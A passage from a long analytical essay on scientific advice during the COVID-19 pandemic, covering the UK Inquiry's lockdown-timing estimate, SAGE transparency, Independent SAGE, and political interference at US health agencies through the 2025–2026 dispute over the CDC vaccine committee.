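The Inquiry published its findings on 20 November 2025 and described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". Hallett, its chair, praised the quality of SAGE's advice but thought the government's unclear objectives had made it less useful. She concluded that the compulsory lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced voluntary restrictions sooner. But she thought that by 23 March the four governments were right to impose it.

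The Inquiry's summary added that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure came from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock and colleagues, whose model Ferguson's team at Imperial had developed. They estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave and that 25,600 would have died if lockdown had come a week earlier:

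48,600 − 25,600 = 23,000

The model gave a 95 per cent range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths for the earlier lockdown. Subtracting those figures from 48,600 gives between 10,200 and 32,700 lives saved. The Inquiry's executive summary did not convey this uncertainty, and said that modelling had "established" the result.

Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised that word as too certain. He also checked the model's assumptions with Ferguson. The model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so people would have started keeping apart on 9 March. The Inquiry had presented the 23,000 figure as the effect of moving only the lockdown.

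The difference matters because SAGE was still recommending a limited set of measures in its paper of 9 March, and the Inquiry dates the clear evidence of danger to 13 March. If the government had acted only on 16 March, it would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, because more people would already have caught the virus.

Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive and promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. He also pointed out that Knock and colleagues had not made their assumption about voluntary measures clear, and that Hallett had based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence. This is a fair defence of her conclusion, but it does not make 23,000 the right figure for a lockdown on 16 March.

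Another model produced a larger estimate. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also moved both sets of measures a week earlier, and calculated that England would have had 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and could have ended the full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. Both results support the view that earlier action would have saved many lives, but the gap between them is another reason not to rely on a single number.

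Some statisticians doubt that the compulsory lockdown turned the epidemic around. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, used dates of death and data on how long fatal illness usually lasted to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. His results suggest that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown took effect on 24 March.

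Knock and colleagues had concluded that only full lockdowns brought R below 1. *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (Wood and Wit, 2021) re-examined that conclusion by rebuilding the model behind it. Even the simplest version of the model divided each region's population into 684 groups by features such as age and stage of illness. Wood and Wit warned that such detail can make a model more realistic but also adds assumptions that are hard to check.

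If Wood is right, the voluntary measures caused much of the fall in infections, and the legal order mattered less than the Imperial team thought. That would weaken the case for a compulsory lockdown but not the case for acting earlier, because voluntary measures on 9 March would also have prevented infections. Hallett takes a similar view, that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary.

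Other critics go further. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as fact. UnHerd (2025) cited Wood's work and the example of Sweden, which did not impose a lockdown and had one of western Europe's lowest excess death rates over the whole pandemic. Freedman had noted in 2020 that Sweden was suffering more deaths than its more cautious neighbours in the first months. Sweden's record shows that a country could avoid a lockdown without the catastrophe some modellers feared, but it does not show that Britain acted soon enough.

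A separate objection concerns cost. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) assume that restrictions saved at most 300,000 lives and that each person saved had about ten years left to live, which gives a total of 3 million years of life. They put the cost in borrowing and lost economic activity at £1 trillion, or about £330,000 for each year saved. The body that approves medicines for the National Health Service usually pays no more than £30,000 for a year of life.

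They accept that some of the harm would have occurred under any policy. Their calculation probably overstates the cost of the restrictions, because frightened people would have stayed at home and spent less anyway. It is also a better argument against long restrictions than early ones, since earlier action might have halved the length of the first lockdown.

### Recruiting experts for the next emergency

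Hallett judged SAGE's consensus process effective on the whole and did not want to replace it, but she wanted SAGE to choose from a wider range of people. She recommended that the Government Office for Science keep a register of experts willing to advise in different kinds of emergency, and refresh it regularly through open calls for applications so that scientists the chairs did not already know could put themselves forward.

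The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that the office already had a register for SAGE. It promised to improve expert selection during 2026 and to look for people from more disciplines and institutions. But it described open calls only as a "longer-term ambition". It worried about how many people might apply, how officials would assess them, and whether they could use a very large register quickly in a crisis.

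These are reasonable concerns, and the government suggested it might use smaller calls to fill particular gaps. Until it does, officials will still choose most of the people, and they may again favour those they know.

Hallett also suggested that SAGE's minutes state how confident it is and explain the main uncertainties, and that SAGE offer ministers a range of options. She wanted governments to tell advisers more about their strategy and objectives, which would have helped Edmunds in early March 2020. She did not include these changes in her five formal recommendations on scientific advice. The government responded in detail only to the formal recommendations and said it had passed the report's other findings to its policy teams.

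## Published, overruled and rival advice in the UK after March 2020

### "Following the science"

Speakers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences the UK government held on the pandemic between 17 March and 17 April 2020. This was fairly accurate at the time, because ministers were adopting most of what SAGE advised. Hallett still criticised the phrase for implying that scientists had made the decisions. SAGE had no remit to consider what a lockdown would do to the economy, so ministers had to weigh that themselves. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, told her Inquiry that the phrase gave ministers a "shield" when a decision was unpopular.

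The phrase "following the science" also wrongly suggested that scientists held a single settled view. SAGE's minutes left out minority opinions, and its advice had changed within two weeks in March. People who knew only that ministers were following the science could not tell whether a new policy came from new evidence or a different political choice.

Johnson told the Inquiry that a conversation with Whitty on 28 February had convinced him that only elected politicians could settle many of the moral dilemmas ahead, yet his government kept using the phrase. Angela McLean thought the staging of the press conferences made matters worse, because scientific advisers stood beside ministers and nobody represented other kinds of evidence.

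Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no problem with the phrase, since politicians considered the advice and then took the decision. They did, but viewers could not have learned that from the phrase. Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, was clearer on 23 April, when she said that the science would "never be exact" and that she would have to make judgements. Hallett suggests "informed by the science" instead, though she admits that this also leaves out the other considerations. She thinks the original phrase may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received.

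### How SAGE's advice became public

At first, nobody outside government could check which science the ministers were following. By convention, the government released SAGE's minutes only after an emergency ended. Security and ministers' need to consider options in private were also concerns. Vallance pressed for publication and got approval from the Cabinet Office, which controlled the decision.

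| Date in 2020 | What the government published |
|---|---|
| 20 and 30 March | The first two batches of SAGE papers |
| 4 May | The names of SAGE participants who agreed to it |
| 29 May | The minutes of all SAGE's meetings so far |
| 12 October | The minutes of 21 September |
| 30 October | The minutes of 17 and 24 September |

From 29 May the government usually published SAGE minutes within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publication would endanger national security. The minutes from September, when SAGE and Johnson disagreed, took three to six weeks to appear. *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020) and *SAGE 59 minutes* (2020) both came out the day before Johnson announced a second lockdown.

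Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, thinks the early secrecy probably cost lives. He argues in *The Lack of Transparency about COVID Science Will have Cost Lives* that outside scientists would probably have spotted SAGE's mistake about how fast infections were doubling. But SAGE had changed its advice by mid-March, so those scientists would have needed the minutes almost at once to make a difference.

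Vallance told the Inquiry that openness also had a "chilling effect" on what people were willing to bring to SAGE. Yates replies that the minutes were closer to a consensus statement than a transcript. This is a good answer for the minutes but a weaker one for the papers, some of which carried their authors' names. Whitty wanted publication to be the default but worried that naming scientists would expose them to threats.

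### A subsidy without advice

Although SAGE's advice was published, ministers did not have to ask for it. In May and June 2020 the Treasury designed Eat Out to Help Out, which paid half the cost of restaurant food and soft drinks from Monday to Wednesday in August. openDemocracy reports that nobody consulted Whitty, Vallance or SAGE about the scheme. According to The Irish News' *Eat Out to Help Out protected workers from ‘devastating’ job losses* (2023), even the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said he first heard of it when the government announced it on 8 July.

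The Treasury gave its reasons in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026). It feared mass unemployment and assumed that restaurants would follow safety measures that health and scientific experts had helped to design. But those measures dealt with how to run a restaurant safely, not whether the government should pay to get more people into restaurants.

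Vallance told the Inquiry that the scheme was "highly likely" to have increased deaths. BBC News reports that Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor when the scheme ran, maintained that it had prevented "devastating" job losses and had not caused the second wave. Both could be right, because the scheme could have added infections without causing the second wave. Ministers were entitled to accept some extra infections to protect jobs, but they decided without an estimate of how many there would be.

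### The circuit breaker

By September infections were rising in every age group. *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), the record of the meeting on 21 September, recorded that new infections might be doubling in as little as seven days. At that rate, there would be sixteen times as many after four weeks. SAGE advised that reversing the rise would take a package of measures, and its list included a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level.

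Johnson had sought other opinions the evening before, at a video meeting on whether the government should intervene. The briefing pack, *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), lists Vallance, Whitty, McLean and John Edmunds among those attending. It also lists three scientists known for their doubts about lockdowns: Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan of Oxford, and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. According to the *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), Edmunds and Gupta each supplied a paper.

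This challenge was a reasonable guard against groupthink, much as Hine had recommended after swine flu. But it left Johnson to decide which expert to believe, the danger Jonathan Van-Tam described. The public could not judge it, because it took place in private.

On 22 September Johnson asked people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close early. When SAGE's minutes came out three weeks later, The Independent noted that he had adopted just one of the measures SAGE proposed. He changed his mind repeatedly during September and October but kept rejecting a circuit breaker. He then imposed a four-week lockdown from 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or possibly prevented it.

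The results of short lockdowns in Wales and Northern Ireland leave it uncertain how much an earlier circuit breaker would have achieved in England. According to the Inquiry's account, reposted by the Devon blogger Owl (2025) in *Covid Inquiry*, Wales began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October but had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. The Inquiry blames this partly on Wales starting too late and relaxing restrictions too quickly. Northern Ireland chose four weeks of restrictions when its advisers had said it needed six, and cases rose by 25 per cent when the restrictions later lapsed for a week. An earlier circuit breaker in England would probably have saved lives, but infections would have started growing again once it ended, and the more transmissible Alpha variant was already emerging in Kent.

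Scientists lost credibility even when ministers finally acted. The government used draft reasonable worst-case scenarios to publicly justify the November lockdown. As in 2009, people mistook the scenarios for forecasts, and newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when events turned out differently.

*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (Michie, Ball, Wilsdon and colleagues, 2022) argues that advisers should say publicly when policy departs from their advice. It cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which is independent of ministers and open about its disagreements. However, that committee sets interest rates itself, while SAGE depends on ministers to listen. Publishing SAGE's minutes promptly would reveal most disagreements without requiring an adviser to publicly criticise the prime minister.

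### Economic advice

Johnson also had to consider the economic effects of a circuit breaker, and he received little help with this. Hallett describes a Treasury briefing for Sunak that called the idea "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". The briefing contained no analysis of what would happen to the economy if the government did nothing and infections kept rising. In October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

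Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury already had enough expertise. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that nobody could meaningfully model the overall cost of a lockdown, because too much depended on the virus and on how people behaved. Epidemiologists faced many of the same uncertainties and still produced scenarios. The Treasury never asked SPI-B about behaviour, though it could have. It later conceded that it should have consulted more outside experts.

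The government did not publish its economic advice. Anyone who read SAGE's minutes in October could see that Johnson had rejected a circuit breaker but could not examine the case against it. If the Treasury's briefing had been public, outside economists could have pointed out that it omitted the cost of doing nothing.

### Independent SAGE

The early secrecy also led to the creation of a rival advisory body, Independent SAGE, in spring 2020. Its founder, Sir David King, had brought the foot-and-mouth modellers to Tony Blair while serving as GCSA. The body's 12 members came from public health, virology, mathematics and behavioural science. It held its first official meeting on 4 May, the day the government named SAGE's participants, according to Clarke's BMJ feature *Covid-19's rebel scientists*.

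The Citizens, an activist group founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, helped to set up Independent SAGE and raised about £40,000 for it from 1,600 donors. The Citizens was funded by grants and donations, including from the Ford Foundation and the investment company of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. King's son, a public relations executive, helped with the media.

Every week Yates or fellow mathematician Christina Pagel presented the latest data online, and members answered questions from the public. About 1,500 people watched live and 10,000 to 20,000 more later. The group wrote reports but did no original research. By October 2021 the media had cited the group more than 85,000 times.

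Independent SAGE repeatedly called for better contact tracing, support for people in isolation, compulsory masks and border restrictions. Pagel said in October 2020 that its advice "very rarely" differed from SAGE's. The two groups also shared members, including the psychologist Susan Michie, and six of the seven members of Independent SAGE's behavioural group sat on SPI-B. The table shows where their positions can be compared.

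| Question | SAGE and its subgroups | Independent SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce infections | Slow the epidemic, then from mid-March 2020 suppress it | Eliminate the virus ("zero covid"), from June 2020 |
| A circuit breaker in autumn 2020 | Put it on the list of measures on 21 September | Supported it only after SAGE had |
| Lifting England's last restrictions in July 2021 | Modelled the effects of lifting them | Members signed a letter calling it "a dangerous and unethical experiment" |

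Michie and colleagues complain that in July 2021 SPI-M did not model what would happen if restrictions stayed, apparently because the government had not asked. They say SAGE's experts were not allowed to address questions the government had not put to them. This is an overstatement, since the modellers often started work without a commission. But the missing scenario mattered, because nobody can judge how much harm lifting restrictions would do without estimating what would happen if they stayed.

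Independent SAGE's supporters valued its openness most. Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, said it had "set a new standard for science policy making". The group explained the data every week while few official advisers were speaking to the press, and it could take up subjects that ministers preferred to avoid.

Critics objected to the name Independent SAGE. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, thought it had "almost certainly created confusion". Vallance found it odd that members of SPI-B had joined a committee "set up to challenge the government committee". Yates replied that the group aimed to communicate science openly and that its advice largely agreed with SAGE's. Cadwalladr said its purpose was to challenge the government's claim to be following the science. A group can challenge ministers without challenging their scientists, but this group's name implied that the official scientists were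 not independent.

Others thought the group presented advocacy as science. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argued that scientists can assess the harms and benefits of a policy but cannot conclude what people should do unless the answer is "barn-door obvious". Deenan Pillay, the virologist who chaired the group in 2021, said he had held much the same view before the pandemic but now believed that science "has had to become political". Pielke would accept this as long as the advocacy was open. Advocacy is harder to reconcile with King's original promise of "robust, unbiased advice", because the case for zero covid rested partly on a judgement about how much restriction people should accept.

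The July 2021 letter shows the risk to credibility. It highlighted the health secretary's remark that cases could reach 100,000 a day, but daily cases peaked at around 45,000 that summer. The group replied that people had fortunately been more cautious than the rules required.

Independent SAGE also fell short of its promise to bring different viewpoints into the open. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health, refused to endorse its reports on masks and mass testing, and asked to add a note explaining why. Other members objected. Pillay wrote in an email that minority reports would "significantly reduce our impact", and in September 2020 the group did not renew Pollock's membership. It declined to discuss her departure, but said that industries had exploited admissions of uncertainty to block public health policies. SAGE's minutes omitted dissent too.

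Melanie Smallman, who had worked for two departmental chief scientific advisers, doubted that a more independent group was the solution. Her former colleagues once tried to split their advice to ministers into a paper on the science, which they could publish, and a confidential one on the policy. They gave up after several months because they could not describe the science without revealing the policy.

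Smallman also recalls that King had convened a rival panel before. In 2007 an independent group concluded that culling badgers was not the best way to control tuberculosis in cattle. King, then the GCSA, assembled other experts, who recommended culling in the worst-affected areas. His panel had considered only how culling affected the disease, while the first group had compared it with other measures. Because the panels had asked different questions, making either of them more independent would not have resolved the disagreement.

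### Two rival declarations

In October 2020 scientists also began competing for signatures. On 4 October Gupta and two professors at American universities, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, issued the Great Barrington Declaration. The declaration proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding people at high risk while everyone else lived normally and built up immunity through infection. Bhattacharya later became director of the US National Institutes of Health.

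Other researchers replied in The Lancet later that month with the John Snow Memorandum. They argued that governments could not reliably separate vulnerable people from everyone else, that immunity after infection might not last, and that countries should suppress the virus until vaccines arrived.

Thousands of scientists and doctors signed each statement, but the number of signatures was not evidence of whether shielding would work. Many vulnerable people lived with younger relatives or depended on carers, and the declaration gave only brief suggestions for keeping the virus away from them. The two sides also disagreed about values, since the declaration gave more weight to the harm restrictions did to children and poorer workers. The approval of a vaccine in December greatly strengthened the memorandum's case.

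### Did the rivals change policy?

Pollock credits Independent SAGE with helping to make SAGE's membership and minutes public. The group may have hastened the release of the minutes, but the government had published its first SAGE papers before the group existed, and Pillay does not claim to have influenced when the government released the names. The UK government never publicly considered zero covid, though the idea won more support in Scotland. Pagel remarked that the people who took up the group's recommendations tended to have little power. James Wilsdon, who has studied the group, suggests that it may have pulled the whole debate towards lockdown, which is plausible but has not been shown.

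The sceptics had better access. Heneghan kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November. The sceptics may have influenced Johnson, who rejected a circuit breaker after hearing from them. But he was already wavering and the Treasury also opposed the idea, so nobody can tell how much difference they made. He later ordered the kind of lockdown they had argued against.

The evidence for official advice is stronger. When the Delta variant spread in 2021, all four UK governments delayed lifting restrictions, as their scientists had advised, so that more people could be vaccinated first.

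### The limits on publication

Hallett recommended that in a major emergency governments routinely publish their scientific, economic and social advice and the minutes of advisory groups at the earliest opportunity. She allowed exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response promised to publish technical advice more openly.

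The UK Government supported the principle in March 2026 but kept more discretion. Its guidance says it will publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as and when appropriate", and it promised to try to publish them as soon as practicable. It made no specific commitment to publish economic advice. It also said the government of the day should weigh the risks of publication against factors such as the maturity of the advice and public opinion.

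Some caution about publishing advice is sensible, because early advice may be wrong and details of a weakness in the power grid could help an attacker. Concern about public reaction is a worse reason for secrecy. In his BSE inquiry, Phillips found that withholding doubts to avoid alarm had damaged trust. A prime minister who wanted to reject a circuit breaker could also give this reason for keeping SAGE's advice secret until the decision was made.

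## Political interference with US health agencies, 2020 to 2026

Some of President Trump's appointees tried to rewrite the CDC's findings in 2020, and the White House put heavy pressure on the FDA. British ministers delayed SAGE's minutes and sometimes rejected its advice, but there is little sign that they rewrote its findings.

Much of the evidence comes from the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which reported on the FDA in August 2022 and on the CDC that October. Democrats led the panel (NY1, *House panel accuses Trump officials of repeatedly interfering with CDC during pandemic*, 2022), and its reports use partisan language, but they draw on more than 200,000 pages of documents and long interviews with senior officials. Some of the most damaging testimony came from people Trump had appointed. Kyle McGowan, a Trump appointee and former CDC chief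 of staff, called the CDC report "serious and fair" (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

### Briefings, guidance and the weekly report at the CDC

The White House first restricted what CDC scientists could say in public. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who ran the agency's centre for respiratory diseases, told journalists that the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt daily life. Share prices fell and Trump was angry. The next day the CDC identified the first American infection with no link to travel, and the White House ordered that all media requests about the virus go through the vice-president's office. The CDC had held 17 telephone briefings in January and February, but did not hold another until mid-June. Nobody formally banned the briefings, but the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told the subcommittee that "for a while, none of our briefings were approved".

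Officials also edited the CDC's guidance. Redfield said the agency usually could not issue any until the White House budget office agreed, and The Hill's *Trump officials interfered with CDC guidance for political purposes, House panel finds* adds that many of the reviewers had no background in infectious diseases. On 22 May 2020, for example, the CDC advised religious communities to consider suspending choirs. It had published a study that month of a choir practice in Washington state, after which 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable COVID-19. A day later it replaced the page with a version that omitted the advice about choirs, because the White House had not cleared the original. A president may decide that freedom of worship matters more than preventing some infections, but pastors who read the new page would not have learned from it that singing was dangerous.

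In August 2020 officials outside the CDC helped write its advice on testing. The agency had recommended testing everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. On 24 August it posted new advice that contacts without symptoms did "not necessarily need a test" unless they were vulnerable or a doctor or health official recommended one. Infected people without symptoms can pass on the virus, so the change would cause health departments to miss more cases.

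Brett Giroir, the health department official in charge of testing, defended the new advice by saying that a negative result soon after exposure can give false reassurance. That is true, but it is a reason to test later or twice rather than not at all. The CDC reversed the advice on 18 September. In March 2021 the agency's own review listed the testing advice among guidance that was not "primarily authored by CDC staff" (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Clyburn Responds to CDC Review Confirming Trump Administration Undermined Guidance*, 2021).

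The CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* should have been harder to change, because doctors rely on it as a scientific journal. In May 2020, health department officials altered an article to play down evidence of the virus's early spread. The health secretary, Alex Azar, then told the CDC to change how it edited the journal. According to McGowan and his deputy, Azar warned that the department would otherwise take over approval of the articles. Paul Alexander, an adviser in the department's press office, called one forthcoming report "garbage" and wanted the CDC to dismiss staff.

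The Select Subcommittee found that appointees tried to influence or block at least 19 scientific reports and managed to alter or delay at least five. The CDC's scientists therefore seem to have resisted most of the attempts. Redfield had assured a Senate panel in 2020 that the journal's scientific integrity had never been compromised. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Trump’s CDC changed coronavirus reports under political pressure, U.S. House panel finds* contrasts his statement with the later findings.

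### Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma

At the FDA, the pressure was over which treatments to permit. In an emergency, the agency can authorise an unapproved use of a drug if the drug may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. On 19 March 2020, Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, could be a "game changer", and he then promoted a French study of 36 patients. The FDA authorised emergency use of the drug on 28 March.

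It is unclear whether political pressure produced the authorisation. The law allows the FDA to act on weak evidence, and Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022) notes that many researchers then hoped existing antiviral drugs would work. The interference is much clearer after 15 June, when the FDA withdrew the authorisation because the drug was probably ineffective and could harm the heart. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, and a White House volunteer, Steven Hatfill, campaigned to restore it. Hatfill drafted a new application and had a Michigan hospital group submit it, telling a doctor there never to mention his name and the White House together. The FDA refused the application in August. Navarro dismissed the Select Subcommittee's account as partisan and kept defending the drug.

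The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, handled convalescent plasma less well. This treatment gives patients antibodies from the blood of people who have recovered. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) thought the evidence was too weak, and Trump accused the FDA of stalling. The agency authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention opened. At a White House press conference, Hahn said that plasma would have saved 35 out of every 100 sick people.

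He had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. In the study behind the figure, 13.7 per cent of patients who received plasma with few antibodies died within a week, compared with 8.9 per cent of those who received plasma with many:

(13.7 − 8.9) / 13.7 ≈ 35 per cent fewer deaths, but 13.7 − 8.9 ≈ 5 lives per 100 patients

The study also had no comparison group of patients who did not receive plasma, so it could not show that plasma had saved even those five lives. Hahn apologised publicly without first clearing it with the administration. His mistake may have been honest, but the FDA's press chief had advised him to "message positive always". Few people would also have had time to check a claim prepared for a press conference the day before a party convention.

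### Why the FDA held its ground on vaccines

The FDA wanted vaccine makers to monitor at least half of their trial volunteers for two months or more after the last dose. It chose this period after reviewing how soon harmful effects usually appear, and told the companies during the summer. By September it was clear that no company could meet this standard before the presidential election on 3 November.

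The White House then held up the formal guidance for weeks. Trump called the guidance "a political move". His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, and other officials questioned its two-month requirement, and Hahn refused to change it because "any changes would be obviously reported and would further reduce vaccine confidence". On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside vaccine committee. The agency told the White House but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows told Hahn the guidance was approved.

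The FDA succeeded partly because the White House had very little left to block. The companies already knew what data the agency expected, and nine of them had publicly promised in September to apply only after large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. They needed people to trust their vaccines, so they had no interest in a weaker standard. The agency also had its own way to publish the standard, because it had to brief its advisory committee. It had chosen a general rule before anyone knew the trial results, which made it difficult to claim that scientists had picked the number to hurt Trump. Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines, also pointed out to Hahn that the World Health Organization was proposing a stricter standard.

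The CDC had few of these advantages when the White House edited its guidance. It had no applicants who depended on a known standard, and it needed clearance for almost everything it published.

Meadows pressed the FDA again in December. Pfizer had applied for authorisation of its vaccine on 20 November, and the FDA's committee discussed it on 10 December. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency would authorise the vaccine. The next day Meadows reportedly told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise it by nightfall. The FDA met the deadline, but the pressure probably changed only the hour of the announcement. It was fair for the White House to question whether waiting two months was worth the lives that an earlier vaccine might save, but it could have made that argument to the FDA's committee in public.

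### Where direction becomes interference

Trump's defenders can reply that voters elect the president but not the CDC's scientists, and that a president who could not direct the agencies would be responsible for a pandemic response that other people controlled. The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* in June 2025. The Court upheld the arrangements for an expert panel on preventive medicine because the health secretary could dismiss the panel's members and block its recommendations.

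The argument justifies some of what the subcommittee called interference. Redfield wanted to keep cruise ships from sailing until March 2021, but Vice-President Mike Pence decided against it after the industry lobbied. CDC experts wanted to require masks on public transport, but officials told them it would not happen. Both decisions may have led to more deaths. But they were choices about how much restriction and economic loss to accept. Politicians are entitled to make such choices and should explain them.

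Direction becomes interference when officials change a scientific finding, prevent scientists from reporting it, or present a political choice as the scientists' own. Publishing advice under the CDC's name that its scientists did not support was interference, whereas refusing to pay for more tests would have been direction. The border order of 20 March 2020, which used the CDC's public health powers to turn migrants back, was also interference. Martin Cetron, who led the agency's quarantine work, said the text was "handed to us" and withdrew from working on it. Presidents may restrict immigration, but the stated reason for this order was medical, and the CDC's own specialist did not accept it.

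### Rules on scientific integrity

*Scientific Integrity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the CDC, the FDA, the NIH and the office that prepares for health emergencies. In 2020, none of the four had a procedure that defined political interference or explained how staff should report it. Only the NIH covered the subject in its training.

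The four agencies identified no formal complaints of interference from 2010 to 2021, KVIA reports. But employees told GAO that they had seen what looked like interference and had not reported it because they feared retaliation, did not know how, or assumed their leaders already knew. A few at the CDC and the FDA believed it had led to findings being altered or suppressed, according to HSToday. GAO interviewed only 16 employees, so it could not estimate how common this was, but their accounts show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

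In 2024, under President Biden, the health department adopted a policy that prohibited political interference in research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies they had in January 2021. He also ordered them to put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, so a scientist with a complaint about one appointee may now have to take it to another.

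### PCAST and its former members

PCAST played almost no visible part in the pandemic response in 2020, though it could have given Trump a second opinion, as PSAC had given Eisenhower. Trump did not re-establish the council until October 2019, and he drew most of its first members from industry. Its main report in 2020 was about industries such as AI and quantum computing. For the pandemic, the White House relied on a coronavirus task force led by Pence.

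Ten people who had served on President Obama's PCAST formed a shadow group that spring. They included John Holdren, Eric Lander and Harold Varmus, who had co-chaired the council when it assessed swine flu in 2009. From May 2020 the group published reports on subjects such as medical stockpiles and public health data. Unlike in 2009, nobody in the White House had asked for their advice, and there is no good evidence that the reports changed its policy. Lander gained far more access to the White House in 2021, when Biden made him science adviser.

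### The vaccine committee since June 2025

In 2020, Trump's appointees mostly tried to change what scientists wrote. In 2025, during his second term, the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines, replaced the scientists on the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which has recommended how to use vaccines since 1964. ACIP's advice matters more than most committees' because it affects what insurers cover once the CDC adopts it. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

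| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 members of the committee |
| 27 August 2025 | The White House dismisses the CDC's director, Susan Monarez |
| September–December 2025 | The new committee weakens advice on several vaccines, including hepatitis B for newborns |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of vaccines it recommends for all children |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge blocks 13 of Kennedy's appointees and the January changes |
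| June 2026 | A new charter narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines |
| 10 August 2026 | Trump signs an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children |
| 6 October 2026 | An appeals court hears the government's case for restoring the appointees |

Kennedy said the old committee had too many conflicts of interest and approved nearly every vaccine put before it. Links to industry are a fair concern for any advisory body, but members already had to declare their interests and abstain from voting when they had a conflict. Kennedy could have removed particular members or tightened those rules.

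Monarez had been in office for less than a month, and a gunman had attacked the CDC's headquarters earlier in August. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy denied demanding advance approval and said she had told him she was not trustworthy. If Monarez is right, this was very direct interference, because a director who promises approval in advance cannot take the evidence into account.

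The new committee's first changes were fairly narrow. In September 2025 it voted against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). The cut in January 2026 was much larger and followed Denmark's example. Techdirt, a site hostile to Kennedy, found no indication that even his own committee had asked for it. The site also quotes a Danish official as saying that Denmark has free health care for everyone and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against.

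The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Judge Brian Murphy ruled for them in March, finding that federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced and that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked the appointments and set aside the new committee's votes. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the government appealed only the block, which left the rest of the ruling in place.

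The law professor Jonathan Turley criticised the ruling in *Murphy's Law* (Turley, 2026), noting that the Supreme Court had twice rebuked Murphy in immigration cases. Those rebukes are weak evidence about whether he was wrong in this case. The appeals judges raised a more serious problem at the October hearing. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order did not explain what legal authority he had to block the appointees. A court may be able to find that a minister chose advisers unlawfully and still lack the power to remove them.

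The ruling restored the old advice, but the committee did not meet in the following months to produce any new advice. The government said this was because courts might block any new members too. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill*, gives the example of a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. The FDA approved it, but the CDC made no recommendation on who should get it. Stobbe adds that the dispute has reduced public discussion of reasonable questions, such as whether children could safely have fewer doses.

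Trump's August order bypassed the committee. The order made clear who had made the decision, but no working committee had reviewed the evidence for it. That same week, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026), Kennedy was recruiting for a second vaccine committee, which had not met since 2024. In November the health department was still accepting nominations for ACIP, due by 31 December 2026.

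### Rival recommendations

Medical societies and states have filled part of the gap. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own childhood schedule, which still includes vaccines the CDC dropped in January. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint advice, and several north-eastern states did much the same. The Vaccine Integrity Project at the University of Minnesota reviews the evidence and publishes its search methods so others can check them.

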